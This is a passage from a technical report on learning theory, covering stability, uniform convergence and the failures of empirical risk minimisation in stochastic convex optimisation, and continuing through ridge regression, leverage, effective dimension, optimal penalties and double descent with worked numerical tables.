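The training loss now has exactly one minimiser. Without the norm limit, the best value of every hidden coordinate would be 1, because only the new term depends on it. The norm limit rules this out, and the minimiser instead lies on the boundary of the ball, with norm exactly 1. For any w of norm 1, the sum Σ aⱼwⱼ² lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the sum. The sum averages 1/2 over random masks, so the unique minimiser has a test loss of at least 1/2, compared with 0.01 for zero weights.

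The added term gives the loss curvature in every direction, but the curvature in coordinate j is only 0.02 · 2⁻ʲ. With 20 examples, the first hidden coordinate is typically around position one million, where the curvature is practically zero.

### Why the penalised problem is still learnable

An L2 penalty has the same curvature λ in every coordinate, including those no example has revealed. In the original example, the penalty makes zero the only minimiser. In the variant, the weight on a hidden coordinate j would be 1 with no penalty or norm limit, and a penalty of λ = 0.02 reduces it to less than 2⁻ʲ. The stability theorem assumes only that the loss is convex and Lipschitz, so the guarantee of √2·LB/√n applies here in any dimension.

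Uniform convergence still fails after adding the penalty. Putting a weight t on a coordinate that stays hidden in training raises the training objective by λt²/2 but the test objective by λt²/2 + t/2, so the two differ by t/2 at this point. This can happen arbitrarily close to the minimiser, so considering only good solutions doesn't restore uniform convergence. In binary classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this example to show that the equivalence fails for general convex losses, and that stability can explain learning where uniform convergence cannot.

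The same calculation, which Avetisyan and colleagues also give, shows why a general convex problem needs an accurate solver. With λ = 0.02 and t = 0.1, the training objective is only 0.0001 above its minimum, but the test loss is 0.05 above its minimum. A solver that stops within 0.0001 of the minimum training objective could return this point. The square root in the earlier bound on solver error is therefore unavoidable in general, although linear prediction tolerates more solver error.

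No norm limit chosen in advance can replace the penalty in this problem. If the centre c is always zero, a limit of r lets the learner put weight r on a hidden coordinate, which gives a test loss of r/2, so r has to shrink to zero. But if c is always the vector e₁, with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, a limit of r below 1 leaves a test loss of at least (1 − r)/2, so r has to approach 1. A single penalty works in both cases. It gives zero weights when c = 0, and it gives exactly e₁ when c = e₁ as long as λ is at most the fraction of training examples in which the first coordinate is visible. That fraction is close to 1/2, so λ = 0.02 is safely below it.

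The penalty also has limits, because the stability proof requires each example's loss to be convex, not just their average. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a construction by Sekhari and colleagues (2021) in which only the expected loss is convex. In that setting, stochastic gradient descent is guaranteed to learn, but minimising the training loss plus a regulariser chosen independently of the sample is not.

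### How many dimensions a failure requires

A problem with 2ⁿ dimensions is hardly realistic, since 2ⁿ has more than 3,000 digits when n = 10,000. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) showed that a number of dimensions proportional to n is enough.

In d dimensions, there are at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors of which no two have an inner product above 1/2. Feldman hides these directions instead of coordinates. Each example contains a random subset V of the directions, including each with probability 1/2, and its loss is

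max{1/2, the largest ⟨v, w⟩ over v in V}.

When n is at most d/6, the probability that at least one direction is missing from all the training examples is above 1/2. If w equals that direction, its inner products with all the other directions are at most 1/2, so it attains the minimum training loss of 1/2. On fresh examples, its loss is 1 with probability 1/2 and 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 3/4. Zero weights have a test loss of 1/2. So with 10,000 examples in 60,000 dimensions, an ERM solution can have an excess risk of 1/4.

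Feldman also ruled out several possible remedies. A smooth version of the loss still allows an excess risk of 1/128. ERM can also fail on a version that is easy to compute because it uses an error-correcting code to choose the directions.

An L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, does not prevent the failure either. Feldman shifts the smooth construction to a region where the relevant weights are all positive. The L1 penalty is linear there, so subtracting the same linear function from every example's loss cancels it and keeps the loss convex. For λ up to 1/√d, the penalised minimiser can still have an excess risk of 1/128. Subtraction cannot cancel an L2 penalty in this way. The loss would have to contain −(λ/2)‖w‖², which curves downward, so its other terms would need enough upward curvature to keep it convex, and the penalised objective would still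 have that curvature.

Plain ERM can fail even in low dimensions if the loss can be arbitrarily steep. Feldman shows this with two weights and losses between 0 and 1. The hidden directions are evenly spaced points on a circle, and the loss rises sharply from 0 to 1 close to each point in V. With m points the slope is m²/2, so a steeper loss allows more points. For any number of examples, m can be made large enough that some point probably never appears in training.

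### The worst case for plain ERM

For a given number of dimensions, three sample sizes differ: the number of examples needed to make the training and test losses close for all weights, the number needed to make every ERM solution good, and the number the best learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) notes that the first is always at least as large as the second, and the second at least as large as the third.

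For convex losses with L = B = 1 and a target error of ε, uniform convergence takes about d/ε² examples. Feldman proved that ERM needs at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε², but could not determine whether this was enough. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that it is, up to logarithms. The excess risk of the worst ERM solution is therefore of order

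d/n + 1/√n.

ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence because a large gap between training and test loss does not by itself make ERM choose a bad solution. Once n is well above d, every direction in Feldman's example appears in some training examples. A few directions appear less often than expected, so their training loss is lower than their test loss by up to about √(d/n). But each appearance raises the training loss above 1/2, so zero weights still have a lower training loss and ERM does not choose those directions. To make ERM fail with more data, Feldman includes each direction with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. A direction can then be missing from up to d/(32ε) training examples, but choosing it adds only ε to the test loss.

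The table gives the orders of magnitude for 10,000 examples, without constants or logarithms.

| Dimensions d | Largest gap over all weights, √(d/n) | Excess risk of the worst ERM solution, d/n + 1/√n | Excess risk with the best penalty, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Plain ERM is about as good as penalised ERM while the number of dimensions d is below √n, where n is the number of examples, even in the worst case. The penalty makes a large difference only when d approaches n.

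### When every near-minimiser fails

In Feldman's first example, as in the original hidden-coordinate problem, zero weights minimise the training loss and have the lowest test loss, so the example shows only that some ERM solutions fail. Feldman left open whether a unique minimiser could fail without exponentially many dimensions. Burla and Livni proved that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (February 2026). For every n, they constructed a 1-Lipschitz convex loss in 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, every weight vector whose training loss is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

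Adding a fixed random linear term to Feldman's loss would not have been enough. Such a term could move the minimiser away from zero, but it would have to point towards the hidden direction, which depends on the sample. Linear losses converge uniformly, so their average cannot align with a direction chosen after seeing the data.

Burla and Livni solve this by letting the weights record the training set. Each example is an index between 1 and 2n, and the weight vector has two parts.

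- The first part acts as the record. Each example contributes a linear term that pushes the weights towards a pattern of signs, with −1 at the indices in the training set and +1 elsewhere.
- The second part uses the version of Feldman's loss based on an error-correcting code, which gives every pattern of signs its own direction. Moving far enough in that direction raises the loss on example i only if the pattern has +1 at position i.

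The recorded pattern has −1 at every training index, so moving in its direction does not raise the training loss. At least half of all indices are missing from the training set, so the same move raises the loss on at least half of fresh examples. A final convex term links the two parts by slightly lowering the training loss when the second part points in the direction of the recorded pattern. The second part of the minimiser therefore points in that direction, and the minimiser overfits.

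Every solution with a very low training loss fails in this result, which rules out the explanation that convex problems are learnable because typical solutions of this kind are good and only unusual ones fail. The penalised solution succeeds because it stays further from the minimum, at a training loss higher by order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the known failures cover solutions within about 0.000001 of the minimum, while the penalised solution may be about 0.01 above it. Burla and Livni leave open whether some problem has a distance between these two within which every solution fails.

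The constants in the proof are small, so with L = B = 1 its lower bound on the excess risk is always below 0.006. The penalty's upper bound is 0.0141 for 10,000 examples and does not fall below 0.006 until there are more than 55,000. A stronger proof might give a larger lower bound.

All of these failures are worst cases, with both the loss and the distribution chosen so that ERM fails. They do not show how often such problems arise in practice, and Burla and Livni say their result proves only that a bad problem exists. SVMs and logistic regression are linear predictors, so these failures do not apply to them with a suitable norm limit. The results matter when a single guarantee must cover every convex Lipschitz loss, because plain ERM cannot provide one in high dimensions.

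### How tight is 1/(λn) when the curvature is weak?

Burla and Livni's construction also tests the earlier upper bound for λ-strongly convex losses, which is 2/(λn) when L = 1. For λ between n^(−1.5) and n^(−0.5), they found losses for which the excess risk is at least of order

1/(λn^1.5)

with probability at least 1/2. This is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √n. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.0001 and the upper bound 0.01, leaving out constants.

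At that λ, the upper bound is the accurate one. Burla and Livni note that 1/(λn) is the correct order for λ of at least 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. The loss −zw + (λ/2)w², with fair signs z = ±1 and a weight between −1 and 1, shows why. The training minimiser is z̄/λ if that lies within these limits, and its expected excess risk is then 1/(2λn). Since z̄ is typically about 1/√n in size, a λ well below 1/√n usually pushes the weight to one of its limits. The excess risk is then only λ/2, so the example is no longer informative.

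The earlier lower bound of order 1/√n for any learner still holds when the curvature is weaker. If (λ/2)w² is added to the signed loss used to prove that bound, with λ at most 1/(2√n), the expected excess risk is still at least about 1/(8√n) for one of the two possible means. Up to constants, this bound is stronger than Burla and Livni's when λ is above 1/n. Below 1/n, theirs is stronger and shows that ERM does worse than the best learner.

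The table compares the orders of magnitude for n = 10,000, with all constants set to 1. The upper bound is capped at 1 because the excess risk of a 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball cannot be much larger than that.

| λ | Lower bound for any learner, 1/√n | Burla and Livni's lower bound for ERM, 1/(λn^1.5) | Upper bound for ERM, 1/(λn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
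| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case excess risk is most uncertain at λ = 1/n (0.0001 in the table), where it could be anywhere from about 0.01 to about 1. Burla and Livni still listed the gap between 1/(λn^1.5) and 1/(λn) as an open problem in their ICML 2026 slides.

The lower bound also applies to a penalty that is too weak. Burla and Livni's loss contains explicit quadratic terms that amount to at least (λ/2)‖w‖². Subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² leaves a convex loss, and adding it back as a penalty gives the same minimiser. In the proof, the minimiser's high test loss does not depend on the quadratic terms, so its excess risk is still of order 1/(λn^1.5) when the test loss omits them. A penalty much weaker than 1/n therefore cannot guarantee the 1/√n rate for every convex Lipschitz loss, although a penalty of order 1/√n does.

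## Does the inverse law hold for squared loss?

The inverse law holds for squared loss on average, but not in the worst case. If the labels are bounded, the expected gap between test and training error is at most a constant times 1/(λn), while the uniform stability constant of ridge regression can grow as fast as 1/(λ²n). Ridge regression has an exact solution, which shows that at small λ the gap depends more on the number of features than on λ.

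In this section, the training loss is half the squared error, ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², which keeps factors of two out of the formulas. Minimising its average plus (λ/2)‖w‖² is the same as minimising the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². Hoerl and Kennard's ridge constant k therefore corresponds to λ = k/n here, whereas with the full squared loss it would correspond to λ = 2k/n. Stability and gaps are still in units of squared error.

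### Treating squared loss as Lipschitz

The theorem for Lipschitz losses needs a limit on the slope of the loss, and the slope of the squared error is twice the error. Bousquet and Elisseeff's Example 3 takes labels between 0 and Y and uses 2Y as the limit. Their bound for deleting an example is then 2κ²Y²/(λn), which doubles to 4κ²Y²/(λn) for replacing one. But a slope of at most 2Y requires every error to be at most Y. The errors are that small if predictions also lie between 0 and Y, which ridge regression does not ensure.

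The penalty guarantees something weaker. Zero weights have an average squared error of at most Y², and ŵ has an objective at least as low, so λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ Y². The norm of ŵ is therefore at most Y/√λ, which allows predictions as large as κY/√λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this norm bound themselves, in the lemma that Example 3 cites. With predictions of that size, the lemma's limit on the slope is 2Y(1 + κ/√λ), and the bound for replacing an example becomes

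4κ²Y²(1 + κ/√λ)²/(λn).

For λ well below κ², this grows as 1/λ².

A one-feature example shows that the faster growth does occur. Suppose all 10,000 training examples have x = √λ and y = 1. The ridge weight is then 1/(2√λ). At λ = 0.01, the weight and the prediction at x = 1 are both 5, although no label exceeds 1. Replacing one training example with x = 1, y = 0 lowers the weight to about 4.975 and the squared error at the new example from 25 to about 24.75. This change of 0.25 is about six times the limit of 0.04 in Example 3.

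| λ | Bound from Example 3 | Actual change in squared error | Bound with the lemma's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0027 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 23 | 426 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 1,389 | 40,804 |

As long as λn is large, the actual change is about 1/(4λ²n), so no bound proportional to 1/(λn) can cover every data set.

Rudin's *Stability Analysis for Regularized Least Squares Regression* (2003) states the missing assumption in its version of Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, which requires one constant to bound the learned function's outputs for all inputs and all training sets. A learner can meet this condition by restricting its weights to norm at most B, and the theorem for Lipschitz losses then applies unchanged.

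Another remedy is to clip the predictions. *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* (2022) takes labels between −1 and 1 and clips predictions to the same interval, which never increases the squared error and makes the clipped loss Lipschitz. This only partly improves uniform stability, because training still uses the unclipped loss and a large error can still move the weights a long way. Clipping limits only how much that movement changes the measured loss. It removes one of the two factors of (1 + κ/√λ) from the worst-case bound, which still grows as λ^(−3/2).

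### Smooth losses are steep only where they are large

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David avoid a fixed limit on the slope by using smoothness. If a loss is β-smooth and never negative, its gradient satisfies

‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖² ≤ 2βℓ(w, z).

A step of length ‖∇ℓ‖/β against the gradient lowers a β-smooth loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β). Since the loss cannot fall below zero, it must have been at least that large before the step, so ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ. Half the squared error has β = κ², and the two sides are equal when the input has norm κ.

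This inequality replaces Lipschitz continuity in the stability proof. As before, λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² is at most 1/n times the sum of two differences in loss, one for each exchanged example. Smoothness bounds each difference by √(2βℓ)·‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ + (β/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖², where ℓ is the loss at the exchanged example under the weights trained on it. If λ is at least 4β/n, the quadratic terms contribute at most a quarter of the left side, so ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ is at most a constant times √β/(λn) times the sum of the two √ℓ terms. Multiplying this distance by the slope of the loss, which is of order √(βℓ), gives a change in loss of order βℓ/(λn).

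Each exchanged example belongs to the training set that produced the weights, so its expected loss is the expected training loss. Taking expectations gives

expected gap ≤ (96β/(λn)) · E[Fₛ(ŵ)].

Most of the constant 96 comes from loose steps in the textbook's proof. We can reduce it to 64/9, or about 7.1, by using the strong convexity of both objectives, as in the sharp proof for Lipschitz losses, and bounding the cross terms more carefully.

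The training loss of ŵ is at most the average loss of zero weights, because otherwise zero weights would have a lower objective. With labels between 0 and Y, the average squared training error is therefore at most Y², and the expected gap is at most 7.1κ²Y²/(λn). This bound has the same form as the one in Example 3, with a somewhat larger constant, but requires no assumption about the size of the predictions.

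### Why the average is the right measure here

Uniform stability must hold even at the point with the largest possible error, which can be of order κY/√λ. On-average stability weights each point by its probability, and a point that is common in the data cannot keep a large error because the fit adjusts to it.

The one-feature example shows this adjustment. Suppose a fraction p of the population has x = 1, y = 0 and the rest has x = 0.1, y = 1, with λ = 0.01. The weight is close to 5 when p is tiny, about 3.3 when p is 1%, and about 0.76 when p is 10%. With 10,000 examples, the expected gap is largest when p is about 1%, and even then it is only about 0.0008. The worst-case change of 0.25 occurs only when the training set has almost no examples with x = 1.

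If the labels are unbounded, uniform stability fails, because a single example with a large enough label can move the weights any distance. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) uses ridge regression with unbounded labels to show that averaged measures of stability can still be finite. Its bounds depend on how quickly the probability of large labels falls off.

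The same paper shows why the choice of average matters. It describes a classification rule that copies the label of the nearest training example if that example is extremely close, and otherwise predicts a fixed class. Deleting an example hardly ever changes the prediction at a fresh point, so the rule is very stable there. Yet its training error is zero regardless of its test error, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. Averaging over fresh points misses this overfitting. On-average stability, as defined in this report, detects it because it compares losses at the replaced example.

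### Ridge regression solved exactly

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors and y the vector of labels. Setting the gradient of the ridge objective to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + λnI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every λ above zero, because adding λnI makes all eigenvalues of the matrix at least λn.

The fitted values are linear in the labels. If yᵢ rises by 1 while everything else stays the same, the fitted value at xᵢ rises by

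hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λnI)⁻¹xᵢ,

the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on the features and λ but not on the labels. A leverage near 1 means that the fit almost reproduces the example's own label, whatever that label is.

Leverage also tells us what would happen if we left the example out. Let ŵ₋ᵢ be the ridge solution without example i, with λn unchanged, and let p = ⟨ŵ₋ᵢ, xᵢ⟩ be its prediction for the missing example. If we put the example back with p as its label, ŵ₋ᵢ fits it perfectly, so the solution stays the same. Changing the label from p to the true yᵢ then moves the fitted value from p to p + hᵢ(yᵢ − p). The residual of the full fit is therefore (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − p), and

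leave-one-out residual = residual/(1 − hᵢ).

If an example has a leverage of 0.5, its error doubles when we leave it out. The identity gives all n leave-one-out errors from a single fit. It follows from the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix's inverse when one example is added or removed. *An elementary analysis of ridge regression with random design* (Mourtada and Rosasco, 2022) uses the same formula to analyse the test error of ridge regression.

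The penalty limits leverage. An example of norm at most κ has

hᵢ ≤ κ²/(κ² + λn),

so leaving it out multiplies its residual by at most 1 + κ²/(λn). On every data set, then, the average leave-one-out squared error is at most

(1 + κ²/(λn))²

times the average squared error in training. With κ = 1, λ = 0.02 and 10,000 examples, the increase is at most 1%. The general bound for smooth losses allows 48% with the textbook's constant and 3.6% with the smaller one. The exact calculation also does not require λ to be at least 4β/n.

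For labels between 0 and Y, the average squared training error is at most Y², so the leave-one-out error exceeds the training error by at most 2κ²Y²/(λn) plus a term of order 1/(λn)². The leading term is the deletion bound in Example 3. To leading order, that bound therefore holds for the average change in error at the left-out examples, although it does not limit the change at every individual point.

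The expected leave-one-out error equals the expected test error of a ridge fit to n − 1 examples with the same λn, so a bound on one is also a bound on the other. Zhang (2003), in *Leave-One-Out Bounds for Kernel Methods*, uses this approach for regularised kernel methods in general, for both classification and regression. The paper first bounds how far the estimated parameters move, then uses this to bound the expected leave-one-out error and, from that, the expected test error. In an earlier conference paper, *A Leave-One-Out Cross Validation Bound for Kernel Methods with Applications in Learning* (2001), Zhang emphasises that such bounds reflect both how well the method can approximate the target and how much it varies with the sample.

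### Effective dimension

The bound on leverage assumes the worst about each example. Adding up the actual leverages gives a more accurate picture. Let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, which measure how strongly the features vary in each of d perpendicular directions. The leverages add up to

d(λ) = Σ s/(s + λ),

which is the effective dimension. Compared with unpenalised least squares, ridge regression multiplies the fitted weight in each direction by s/(s + λ). A direction with s far above λ keeps nearly all of its weight and counts as almost 1. A direction with s far below λ loses nearly all of it and counts as only about s/λ.

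Effective dimension determines the gap exactly if we keep the inputs fixed and draw new labels for them. Suppose each label is its mean plus independent noise of variance σ². The fit follows the noise in the training labels, which lowers the training error, but it cannot follow the noise in the new labels. The difference in squared error is twice the average product of each label's noise with its own fitted value. The fitted value contains hᵢ times that noise, so the product has expectation hᵢσ². Averaging over the examples gives

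expected in-sample gap = (2σ²/n) · d(λ).

This holds even if the true relationship is not linear.

Suppose we have 100 features whose eigenvalues all equal 1, with 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, so the effective dimension is 100/(1 + λ). The last column shows the values under a pure inverse law, which replaces each s/(s + λ) with s/λ.

| λ | Effective dimension | In-sample gap | Inverse law |
|---|---|---|---|
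| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.198 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Raising λ a hundredfold from 0.01 to 1 only halves the gap, but beyond λ = 9 the gap is nearly proportional to 1/λ. The inverse law therefore holds approximately for large λ, while for small λ the number of features limits the gap to 2σ²·100/n. At λ = 9, however, ridge regression also shrinks the true signal to a tenth of its size in every direction.

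The inverse law is still an upper bound at every λ. For each eigenvalue s, s/(s + λ) is at most s/λ, and the eigenvalues sum to the average squared norm of the inputs, which is at most κ². The in-sample gap is therefore at most 2σ²κ²/(λn). This has the same form as the bound for Lipschitz losses, with the noise variance in place of the squared slope of the loss.

Most data sets have a mixture of strong and weak directions, and the gap follows neither extreme. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on without end, the effective dimension is about 15 at λ = 0.01 and 157 at λ = 0.0001. It grows roughly as 1/√λ, whereas the inverse law would give 164 and 16,449. The gap has no upper limit because there are infinitely many features, but it grows more slowly than the inverse law predicts because most of them are too weak to contribute much.

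This slower growth allows a weaker penalty and a better rate. *Regularized ERM on random subspaces* gives a bound for clipped squared loss that replaces 1/(λn) with 1/(λᵖn), where p is smaller when the eigenvalues decay faster. Balancing this term against an increase in fitting error proportional to λ gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/(1+p)). For eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², p is 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.002 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for the usual 1/√n.

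### From fixed inputs to new ones

*Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) points out that an analysis with fixed inputs measures accuracy only on data already seen. With new inputs, the training data may vary in different directions from the population.

Mourtada and Rosasco bound the cost of this difference. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the noise variance is at most σ² and that every input has norm at most κ. The noise then adds at most

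(1 + κ²/(λn)) · σ²d(λ)/n

to the expected squared error on new inputs, with the effective dimension now computed from the population's eigenvalues. The σ²d(λ)/n in this bound is half the in-sample gap, because the gap also counts the amount by which fitting the noise lowers the training error. If the 100 features in the example are all +1 or −1, κ² is 100. With 1,000 examples, the extra factor is 1.1 at λ = 1 but 11 at λ = 0.01, so the bound is informative only when λ is not much smaller than κ²/n.

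Their proof is a version of the leave-one-out argument. They add an example to the training set, use the Sherman–Morrison formula to compare the fits with and without it, and rely on all n + 1 examples being interchangeable. They note that such arguments are simple but generally bound only the expected error, not the error of a single training run.

When the effective dimension is close to n, assuming fixed inputs greatly understates the excess risk. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) finds that with random inputs, ridge regression behaves as if its penalty were stronger than the chosen λ. The excess risk is also larger by a factor of 1/(1 − d₂/n), where d₂ is the sum of the squares of s/(s + λ), computed at the stronger penalty. For unpenalised least squares with 100 features, d₂ is 100, so the factor raises the excess risk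 from 0.1σ² to 0.11σ² with 1,000 examples, but from 0.91σ² to 10σ² with 110.

### Least squares without a penalty

The upper bound on the gap at λ = 0 suggests that least squares with far more examples than features is stable on average without a penalty. *Average Stability is Invariant to Data Preconditioning* (Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) proves this for random inputs when labels and all permitted predictions lie between −Y and Y.

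The analysis starts from the usual stability argument, which divides by the smallest curvature of the training loss. For squared loss, the resulting bound is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the smallest one. If 50 eigenvalues are 1 and 50 are 0.0001, that ratio is about 500,000, so the bound is useless at ordinary sample sizes.

But the ratio depends on the units of the features, even though the predictions of unpenalised least squares do not. Multiplying a feature by 100 divides its weight by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Any other invertible linear change of coordinates also leaves the predictions unchanged. On-average stability depends only on predictions, so we can compute it in whichever coordinates give the best bound. In coordinates where every eigenvalue is 1, the ratio falls from 500,000 to the number of features, which is 100.

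For half the squared error, their general theorem bounds the expected excess risk by 8Y²d/n, although the bound printed in their corollary for linear regression is 4Y²d/n. They conclude that ill-conditioned data do not by themselves require a penalty, at least statistically. Nearly redundant features can still make the weights erratic, which was Hoerl and Kennard's concern, but the predictions remain stable on average.

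Ridge regression lacks this invariance because its penalty depends on the length of the weight vector in the chosen coordinates. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, scaling it by 10 multiplies the corresponding eigenvalue by 100, so that direction contributes more to the effective dimension at the same λ.

Whether the number of features or the norm of the weights gives the better guarantee depends on the sample size. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz cite a lower bound by Shamir for least squares with d features, n examples, inputs of norm at most 1, weights of norm at most B and targets of absolute value at most Y. The error is at least on the order of the smallest of Y², (B² + dY²)/n and BY/√n. With B = Y = 1 and 10,000 examples, this is 0.0011 for 10 features and 0.01 for 1,000 features. The second term is the smallest in the first case, and BY/√n is the smallest in the second. The two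 terms are equal at about 100 features, or √n.

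## Why can the best ridge penalty be close to zero, or even negative?

The 1/√n rule for λ gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution with a given slope L and norm B. In a particular regression problem, the data often make the loss curved even without a penalty, and the best penalty is then much weaker than the rule suggests. When there are many more features than examples, weak features can shrink the solution so much that the best penalty is zero or negative.

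The training loss is again half the squared error, and penalties from papers that sum the squared errors are divided by n. "Excess error" means the expected squared error on a new example minus the noise variance.

### The best penalty for an evenly spread signal

Suppose the labels are y = ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ². The true weights w* have squared norm r² and point in a random direction, so each of the d squared components averages r²/d. Take one direction in which XᵀX/n has eigenvalue s. Ridge regression multiplies the true weight there by s/(s + λ) and adds noise of variance σ²s/(n(s + λ)²). The expected squared error of the weight is therefore

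[λ²r²/d + σ²s/n]/(s + λ)².

The first term comes from shrinkage and the second from noise. The derivative with respect to λ is

2s(λr²/d − σ²/n)/(s + λ)³,

which is zero at

λ = σ²d/(nr²).

This formula doesn't depend on the eigenvalue, so the same λ is best in every direction, whatever inputs the learner drew. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derive it for independent Gaussian features of equal variance. In that setting it holds for any fixed w*, because the features have the same distribution in every direction. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, obtain it in the limit where d and n grow in proportion.

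To compare this with the worst-case rule, take 100 features that are each +1 or −1, with r² = 1 and noise of ±1. Inputs have norm 10, so weights of norm at most 1 predict values between −10 and 10. Errors can reach 21, so the slope of the loss can reach L = 210. The table treats all eigenvalues as 1, which is nearly true at these sample sizes.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case λ, 2L/(B√n) | 4.2 | 0.42 |
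| Excess error at that λ | 0.65 | 0.088 |
| Average-case λ, σ²d/(nr²) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Excess error at that λ | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Excess error with no penalty | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Setting all weights to zero gives an excess error of 1, so with 10,000 examples the worst-case penalty removes most of the signal. The average-case penalty has little effect on the error.

The two rules differ because the worst-case analysis counts only the curvature that the penalty adds, whereas here the data already have curvature 1 in every direction. A small penalty changes the excess error by about λ²r² − 2λσ²d/n. The first term is the added squared bias and the second is the reduction in variance, so the best λ is of order 1/n. This argument cannot give a guarantee for every distribution, since some distributions have directions with almost no curvature. The average-case formula also depends on σ² and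 r², which the learner has to estimate.

The formula changes when the signal favours some directions. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, measure the error on the training inputs with fresh labels. They find that the best λ equals σ²/n divided by a weighted average of the squared true weights, where a direction with eigenvalue s counts in proportion to s²/(s + λ)³. The best penalty is larger when the signal lies in strong directions, because shrinkage removes less of it there. With eigenvalues 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, ten examples and σ² = r² = 1, the best λ is 0.66 if all the signal lies in the strongest direction, 0.5 if it is spread evenly and 0.31 if it all lies in the weakest.

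On fixed inputs, the best penalty is always positive. Unpenalised fitted values have no shrinkage error, so a slight penalty reduces the noise while adding very little shrinkage error. A negative penalty can help only on new inputs, which may vary in directions absent from the training inputs.

### Double descent

Unpenalised least squares performs worst when the number of examples, n, is close to the number of features, d. With independent features of variance 1, the smallest positive eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is about (1 − √(d/n))², which approaches zero as n approaches d. The total curvature in a direction with eigenvalue s is s + λ, so at λ = 0 the curvature in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue is nearly zero, and a little label noise moves the solution a long way.

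When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. As λ falls to zero, ridge regression approaches the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution. Adding features beyond d = n makes this solution more stable again. Hastie and colleagues explain that extra features spread the same fit over more weights, which shortens the weight vector and reduces its variance. As the model grows, test error therefore falls, climbs to a peak near d = n and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The same peak appears if the model stays fixed and the data grow, so more data can make predictions worse.

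Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with 500 Gaussian features, σ² = 0.25 and r² = 1, for which the best penalty is 125/n. The limiting formulas of Hastie and colleagues give the following results for these values.

| n | Smallest positive eigenvalue | Excess error, no penalty | Best λ | Excess error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 0.003 | 2.35 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
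| 500 | almost 0 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 550 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

As the number of training examples grows from 250 to 450, the error without a penalty triples, reaching more than twice the error of always predicting zero. At 550 examples, label noise in the weakest direction alone adds about 0.21 to the squared error of the weights, although the true squared weight in an average direction is only 0.002. The best penalty cuts this to about 0.00002 by raising the curvature in that direction from 0.002 to 0.23.

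### Why a tuned penalty removes the peak

At the best λ, the expected error in each direction simplifies to

σ²/(ns + nλ),

where nλ = σ²d/r² does not depend on n. Adding a training example never lowers an eigenvalue ns of XᵀX, so it never raises this error. With this argument, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that tuned ridge regression never gets worse on average with more data, for Gaussian features of equal variance and any true weights. The result also holds if nλ stays fixed at any larger value. A similar proof covers growing models, in which the learner sees d random projections of a longer feature vector and tunes λ for each d.

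They found the same behaviour in experiments outside these assumptions. One simulation had 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and almost all of the signal lay in one of the low-variance features. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 examples and again near 30. With tuned ridge regression, the error averaged over 5,000 trials had no peaks, although the best nλ now varied with n. They also classified clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST data set by applying ridge regression to 500 random nonlinear features. The error peaked when the penalty was weak but declined steadily when it was tuned.

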